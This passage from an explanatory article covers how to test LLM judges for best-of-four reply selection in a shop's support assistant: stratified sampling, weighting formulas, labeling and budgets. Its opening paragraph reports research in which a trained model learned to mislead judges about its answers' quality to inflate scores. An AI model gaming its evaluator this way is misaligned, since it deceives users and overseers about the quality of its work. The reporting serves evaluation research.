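With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising along with the training scores, which looks like a success. But when Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from one of the trained models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to mislead judges about the quality of its answers instead of doing what users asked. The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small model scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below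 OpenAI's o3. (The other two models didn't reach the same level on that benchmark.)

A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on stored responses did little to predict the results of training models with it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Gold-standard scores fell when models were trained with the first judge but rose when they were trained with the second. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained without the gold-standard judge's reasoning reached 86.0, almost the same as the smaller reasoning judge, but the models trained with it also had falling gold-standard scores. All these judges had learned from responses that other models wrote before this training began, so those responses couldn't contain tricks that a model would discover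 only by trying to raise its score from the judge.

The experiment is more extreme than choosing among four drafts, because selection doesn't train the assistant. But if a shop later fine-tunes its assistant on the winning drafts, the result is a new policy that the shop's earlier test of the judge doesn't cover. The shop would also need labels from people or objective checks, because the tricks that fool the judge can also fool a stronger model.

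Policies also change without any training. A vendor may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, or the shop may give the assistant access to its order records. The judge can change in the same way if it runs on a rented model. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the transport test on new labels from time to time, and having the judge rescore a fixed set of old responses to see whether its ranking has shifted. Stored responses are better than fresh ones for this rescoring because they are the same each time, so a change in the ranking beyond the judge's usual randomness must come from a change in the judge.

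### When stored responses are good enough

A stored response, however old, is as good a sample of the policy as a new one if the model, system prompt, sampling settings and tools are all unchanged. If the shop had not changed its instructions in June and the vendor had not changed the model, the shop could have used the March sets to test best-of-four selection without reweighting.

The questions have to be current as well. Even if the assistant hasn't changed, customers may ask about different problems in December, such as late gifts, than in March. If the shop has started to sell furniture, its old questions don't cover damaged tables, and the judge may be much worse at comparing replies about them. In that case the old sets still give a fair result for the old kinds of question, and the shop only needs new drafts and labels for the new kinds.

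The shop also shouldn't test the judge on the drafts used to tune it. If the shop tried 20 versions of the judge's instructions on the March drafts and kept the one with the highest recovery, luck would inflate the result, just as it does when the shop pilots several judges and buys the winner. The shop can avoid this by tuning on 250 of the 500 questions and testing on the other 250, keeping all four drafts for each question in the same half.

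## How to choose prompts, samples and labels for a matched test

The shop has chosen an assistant, shortlisted judges and plans to send the best of four drafts. It still needs to know how much better those replies would be than single drafts. What the test measures depends on which questions the shop includes, how it generates and selects the drafts, and who labels them.

### Which prompts

The simplest sample is a random draw of customers' questions from recent weeks, each with the preceding conversation. The result then describes the average customer question. If the shop removes duplicates first, the result describes the average distinct question. Even if a third of customers ask where their parcel is, these questions then count for little. The Chatbot Arena prompts in Landesberg's pilot represent people trying out chatbots, and a list of difficult cases that the support team remembers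 represents only those cases.

A random sample contains few of the rarer questions. Suppose 70% of questions concern delivery, 20% refunds and 10% damaged goods. Of 240 random questions, only about 24 would concern damaged goods, too few for a separate result. The shop can instead stratify, i.e. draw a fixed number at random from each topic, and then weight each topic by its real share:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar{y}_h$$

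Here N_h/N is the topic's share of all questions and ȳ_h is the average result in the sample for that topic. Suppose the shop draws 120, 60 and 60 questions and gets these results, on a scale of 100 points:

| Topic | Real share | Questions tested | Judge's gain over random choice | Gain of a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 70% | 120 | 1 | 5 |
| Refunds | 20% | 60 | 3 | 10 |
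| Damaged goods | 10% | 60 | 8 | 16 |

With the real shares as weights, the judge gains 2.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a recovery of 30%. If the shop forgets the weights, it will calculate a gain of 3.25 points and a recovery of 36%, which would be right for a shop where a quarter of all questions concern damaged goods.

Testing more of the rare questions makes the estimate of the overall gain less precise. If results vary equally within each topic, these 240 questions estimate that gain about as precisely as 203 drawn in proportion to how common each topic is. The shop should test extra rare questions only if it wants a separate estimate for questions about damaged goods.

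Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If ten customers complain about the same courier strike, the judge may make the same mistake ten times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using clustered standard errors in such cases. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The shop can avoid most of the problem by taking one question per customer and sampling over several weeks.

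The final test also needs prompts that had no influence on the choice of judge. Suppose five judges all have a true recovery of 21%, and the shop tries each on 24 prompts. If each measurement has a standard error of 16 points and the errors are independent, the highest of the five measured recoveries would average about 40%. The errors would be correlated because the judges score the same drafts, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the highest would average about 34%.

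*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) addresses the winner's curse among drafts by evaluating the winner with scores that were not used to choose it. When the shop chooses between judges, it can do the same by evaluating the chosen judge on a fresh set of prompts.

### Generating the drafts

The test should use the settings that customers will get, including the model version, system prompt, temperature, length limit and access to order records. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. In best-of-n selection, temperature zero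 would also leave the judge almost nothing to choose between.

The number of drafts should match too. If quality is normally distributed and there are no ties, a test with two drafts would understate the gain from choosing among four by almost half, although recovery would be the same.

If the shop has more drafts per question than it plans to use, it doesn't have to pick a few at random and discard the rest. It can calculate the average result over every possible group of n drafts from the m it has stored. It sorts the drafts by judge score, lowest first, and gives the label of the i-th draft this weight:

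$$w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible groups. The numerator is the number of groups in which draft i ranks highest, so the other n − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 drafts below it. With four stored drafts and n = 2, there are six pairs. From lowest to highest, the drafts rank first in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

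This is an established method. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a version in which one model ranks the responses and another evaluates the winner, and cites 2021 work by Nakano and colleagues. The estimate is unbiased if the drafts are independent draws from the policy. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof for the case where the same score both ranks and evaluates. The shop would use that case to calculate the result of a perfect selector.

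When drafts tie, each gets the average of the weights for the tied positions. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which uses the method for generated images, notes that this is equivalent to breaking ties at random. Shah and Li warn that otherwise the order of the drafts in the file would determine which one gets the higher weight.

Take the earlier judge that scored drafts with labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 at 85, 90, 70 and 70. The two drafts with a score of 70 share the weights 0 and 1/6, so each gets 1/12:

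$$\frac{0.69 + 0.68}{12} + \frac{2}{6}(0.90) + \frac{3}{6}(0.70) \approx 0.764$$

We can check the tied weights with a formula from *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026). It takes the number of groups in which every draft scores 70 or less, which is one here, and subtracts the number in which every draft scores below 70, which is zero. The two tied drafts therefore share one of the six pairs.

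A random choice scores 0.7425 on average and a perfect choice from two drafts scores about 0.798, so recovery on this question is 39%, compared with −27% when the judge chose from all four drafts. The judge does better with two drafts because the draft it wrongly rates highest appears in only half of the pairs.

The method can't estimate the result for more drafts than the shop has stored. All m drafts must also come from one policy, so the shop can't reach eight by adding its four drafts from March to four from today's assistant. Shah and Li point out that four drafts from each of two policies are a different kind of pool from eight drafts from one policy.

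### More prompts or more drafts

If the shop only wanted to know its assistant's average quality, it would get the most from its labels by testing as many questions as possible. With N questions and K responses to each, Miller gives the variance of the average as

$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}{N}$$

V_between measures how much average quality differs from question to question, and V_within how much responses to the same question differ. With a fixed total of T = NK responses, this becomes

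$$\text{Var} = \frac{K\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) concludes that one response per question is best if additional questions are free. In an example from Miller, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers per question can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Using four times as many questions, with one answer each, would reduce it by three-quarters.

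Best-of-four selection needs at least four drafts per question, so the shop's choice is between, for example, 240 questions with four drafts and 120 with eight. Both need 960 labels. If V_m is the noise that remains within a question with m drafts, eight drafts on half as many questions give a more precise result only if

$$V_{\text{between}} < V_4 - 2V_8$$

For the average quality of the chosen replies, this condition rarely holds, because some questions get much better replies than others.

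The answer is less clear for the judge's gain over a random choice, because a difficult question lowers both sides of the comparison. As a rough guide, if a judge's scores never tie and are almost unrelated to quality, and the labels have a standard deviation of 10 points among drafts for the same question, then V₄ is 75 and V₈ is about 23. In that case, eight drafts per question are better if the true gain's standard deviation between questions is below about 5.4 points. If the judge used only two scores, equally often, this limit would fall to about 2.7 points, because averaging over tied drafts already removes much of the noise.

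A sample of 240 questions with four drafts is the safer default, because it includes kinds of question that a smaller sample would miss and because most judges tie often. But using more questions is not always the more efficient way to measure a gain. Shah and Li suggest comparing designs in a separate pilot and choosing the one with the lowest product of cost and variance per prompt.

### Scoring drafts or comparing them

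The judge has to choose in the test exactly as it will in use, because changing from separate scores to direct comparisons can reverse a verdict. With two responses, comparisons raised GPT-5's recovery in Landesberg's experiments from 21.1% to 61.2%. (The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised the overall figures, but both methods faced the same pairs.)

A partial test with four candidates pointed the same way. On 3,741 prompts, combining whatever comparisons were available raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six on smaller samples, comparisons did worse than separate scores:

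| Judge | Prompts | Four separate scores | All six comparisons | Four of the six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, with rough intervals of ±16 and ±25 points for each recovery, though the differences between the methods are probably more precise because both were tested on the same prompts. These results aren't enough to prove that separate scores are better with four drafts, but a shop that had seen only the two-draft result would have been too confident in comparisons.

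Landesberg doesn't establish why the result changed. One possible reason is that with four drafts a judge can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge may also favor whichever draft it reads first. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reduce this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. With four drafts, this takes twelve calls per customer.

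Another option is to score each response several times. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close brought accuracy to 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Averaging more scores per response doesn't always lead to a better choice. In an example from Shah and Li, one response is worth 0 and the other 0.5, and each score is exactly one point too high or too low, with equal probability. The chosen response is worth 0.375 on average with one score per response, but only about 0.344 with the average of two. Real judges don't make errors of this kind, but the example shows why the shop has to test the number of scores it will use.

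### Who labels the drafts

The source of the labels determines what "better" means in the result. Support agents' ratings measure what agents think of a reply, which may not be what customers think. Comparing the refund amount with the order record is objective, but a rude reply with the right amount then scores as well as a polite one. Scores from a stronger model are cheap to collect, but any bias that model shares with the judge makes the judge look better than it is.

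Human labelers should read the drafts in random order, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which draft it chose. It also helps if the same person labels all four drafts for a question, because differences between raters would otherwise look like differences in quality. If that person is strict, all four labels drop equally, which doesn't affect the comparison.

The shop needs labels for all four drafts to calculate recovery and top-1 accuracy. If it labels only the winners, it learns the average quality of the replies it would send, but not whether a random or perfect choice would have been better. To estimate only the gain, it can label the winner and one draft picked at random. This takes at most two labels per question instead of four, but the result for each question is noisier.

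Random labeling errors lower measured recovery but not the average gain. Suppose the true quality of the four drafts has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the labels add independent errors with the same standard deviation. A judge with a true recovery of 40% still gains about 2.1 points. But the best-labeled draft appears 7.3 points above average instead of 5.2, so measured recovery falls to 28%.

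To see how large this problem is, the shop can have a second person label some of the drafts. In the spirit of Shah and Li's method, it can then pick the best draft by the first person's labels and evaluate it by the second person's. In the example, the expected gain is 3.6 points. That is too low, because one noisy label per draft doesn't always identify the best draft, but the true gain of 5.2 lies between this estimate and the inflated 7.3.

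### Labeling only part of the sample

Drafts and judge scores are cheap, so the shop could generate them for thousands of questions and label only some. Landesberg estimates the value of the judge's choices from such data in two steps. A statistical model first predicts each chosen response's label from the judge's scores and other known features, and the labeled prompts then correct the predictions:

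$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\left[\hat f_x + \frac{L_x}{\pi_x}\left(O_{x,i^*} - \hat f_x\right)\right]$$

Here f̂ is the predicted label, L is 1 for labeled prompts and 0 for the others, and π is the probability that the shop labels the prompt. If it labels 10% at random, each correction counts ten times, because it also stands for nine unlabeled prompts. The values of random and perfect choice come from the same procedure, and recovery follows from all three:

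| Prompts with labels | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

The estimates stayed close to the full result, but this was only one benchmark, and 10% of it was still about 490 prompts. A tenth of the shop's 240 questions would be only 24.

In Landesberg's simulations, labeling the prompts on which the judge was least sure, such as those where its two highest scores were close, gave a less precise estimate than labeling prompts at random. The variance was 1.2 times as high when he labeled 25% of the prompts and twice as high at 50%. An ideal allocation would have cut the variance by 45% and 77%, respectively, but it requires knowing in advance where the labels differ most. The gap between the judge's scores was a poor guide to this, because labels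 tended to differ slightly more where the gap was larger.

Liu and colleagues also find that more complex designs rarely improve much on a simple one. They simulated several ways of using a limited number of labels on four datasets that already had human labels. The simple design divides the responses into ten groups by judge score, labels a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels, weighting each group by its share of the responses. Also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced the squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3% in the main comparisons. A method that concentrates labels where the scores seem unreliable beat its own random baseline on 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat the simple design on only four. Unequal labeling can increase the error if the judge is confident about responses on which human labels vary widely.

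Their study estimates average quality, not the value of a choice. To adapt the design, the shop would group whole questions, for example by the average judge score of their four drafts. It would then label all four drafts for each question it samples. If it labels a first batch to decide how to allocate the remaining labels, that batch also counts toward the budget.

### Analyzing the results

To get an interval, the shop resamples whole questions, as Landesberg does. It draws 240 questions with replacement from its original 240, recalculates the gain and recovery, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of results form the interval. If the shop sampled by topic, it should also resample within each topic and apply the same weights.

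All judges should choose from the same drafts. Comparing them doesn't require new labels, and it is more precise than testing each judge on different questions. For two judges A and B, the variance of the difference in their average gains is

$$\text{Var}(\bar A - \bar B) = \text{Var}(\bar A) + \text{Var}(\bar B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\bar A, \bar B)$$

The last term is positive if both judges tend to gain on the same questions. When they pick the same draft, the difference is zero, so only their disagreements add noise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that resampling preserves this advantage only if all results for a prompt stay together.

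Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If the analysis treats two typical models' results as unrelated, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

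A formula from Miller gives the number of questions needed. If the difference between two judges' gains has a standard deviation of 6 points across questions, the shop needs about 70 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and about 280 for a difference of 1 point.

Another reason to report the gain in points alongside recovery is that recovery becomes unstable when the drafts are similar. With J, R and B for the judge's choice, a random choice and a perfect choice, as before, an error in J changes recovery by

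$$\Delta\,\text{Recovery} = \frac{\Delta J}{B - R}$$

Suppose a judge gains 1 point, with a margin of error of 0.8 points. If a perfect choice would gain 10 points, recovery is 10% ± 8 points. If the drafts are so similar that a perfect choice would gain only 2 points, recovery is 50% ± 40 points, even though the customer gets the same improvement. Errors in B and R add further uncertainty.

### A plan for the support assistant

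The shop currently sends one ordinary draft per question, so a random choice among four drafts represents its current quality. If it sent a temperature-zero reply, it would have to label that reply too, as a fifth response. Before the test, the shop decides to introduce best-of-four selection if the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above 1 point.

It draws 300 questions from the past two months, one per customer, and has the assistant write four drafts for each at the normal settings. It sets aside 60 of the questions for choosing a judge. The other 240 form the final test, with 120 on delivery, 60 on refunds and 60 on damaged goods. For each question, one support agent labels all four drafts on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing the judge's scores. A second agent relabels the drafts for 40 of the test questions.

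*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as an illustrative price for a human judgment and $0.01 or less for a judge's. Assuming that a draft also costs a cent, the budget is:

| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts for 300 questions | 1,200 | $12 |
| Judge calls for choosing a judge | 1,920 | $19 |
| Judge calls for the final test | 960 | $10 |
| Labels for choosing a judge | 240 | $1,200 |
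| Labels for the final test | 960 | $4,800 |
| Second labels for 40 test questions | 160 | $800 |
| Total | | about $6,840 |

Labels make up over 99% of the cost. If a stronger model produced the 1,360 labels at 16 times the judge's price (the ratio in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark), they would cost about $220. A reasonable compromise is to use the stronger model for early experiments and support agents for the final test.

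The shop first tries two judges on the 60 questions, testing each with separate scores and with comparisons in both orders. This takes 32 calls per question. With so few questions, a difference of less than about 1.5 points between two options could easily be due to chance, so the shop picks the cheapest option unless another is clearly better. It also checks how much a perfect selector would gain. Labeling errors make this figure too high, so if it is below 1 point, the shop can stop and save $5,600 on labels.

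Suppose it continues with separate scores, and the final test gives the results in the earlier table by topic:

| Result, weighted by topic | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over a random choice | 2.1 points | 1.3 to 2.9 points |
| Gain of a perfect selector | 7.1 points | not calculated here |
| Recovery | 30% | 18% to 41% |

The intervals are calculated assuming that the judge's gain has a standard deviation of about 6 points from question to question. The whole interval for the gain is above 1 point, so the shop introduces best-of-four selection. The three extra drafts and four judge calls cost up to 7 cents per question, or $70 for 1,000 customers. Since the gain was 8 points on damaged goods but only 1 on delivery, the shop might use the judge only for damaged goods and refunds and save 70% of the cost.

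The second set of labels shows how far to trust the recovery figure. If the best draft by the first agent's labels is only 4.5 points above average by the second agent's, a perfect selector's true gain is between 4.5 and 7.1 points, and recovery is between 30% and 47%, even before accounting for sampling error. The estimated gain of 2.1 points doesn't depend on how much a perfect selector would gain.

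If the interval for the gain had been −0.2 to 1.4 points, the shop could have labeled more questions, but it would have had to fix the number in advance. Adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as the result looks good favors lucky results. If the shop later rewrites the assistant's instructions, it needs new drafts and labels to retest selection, because a transport check on the new replies measures only their average quality.
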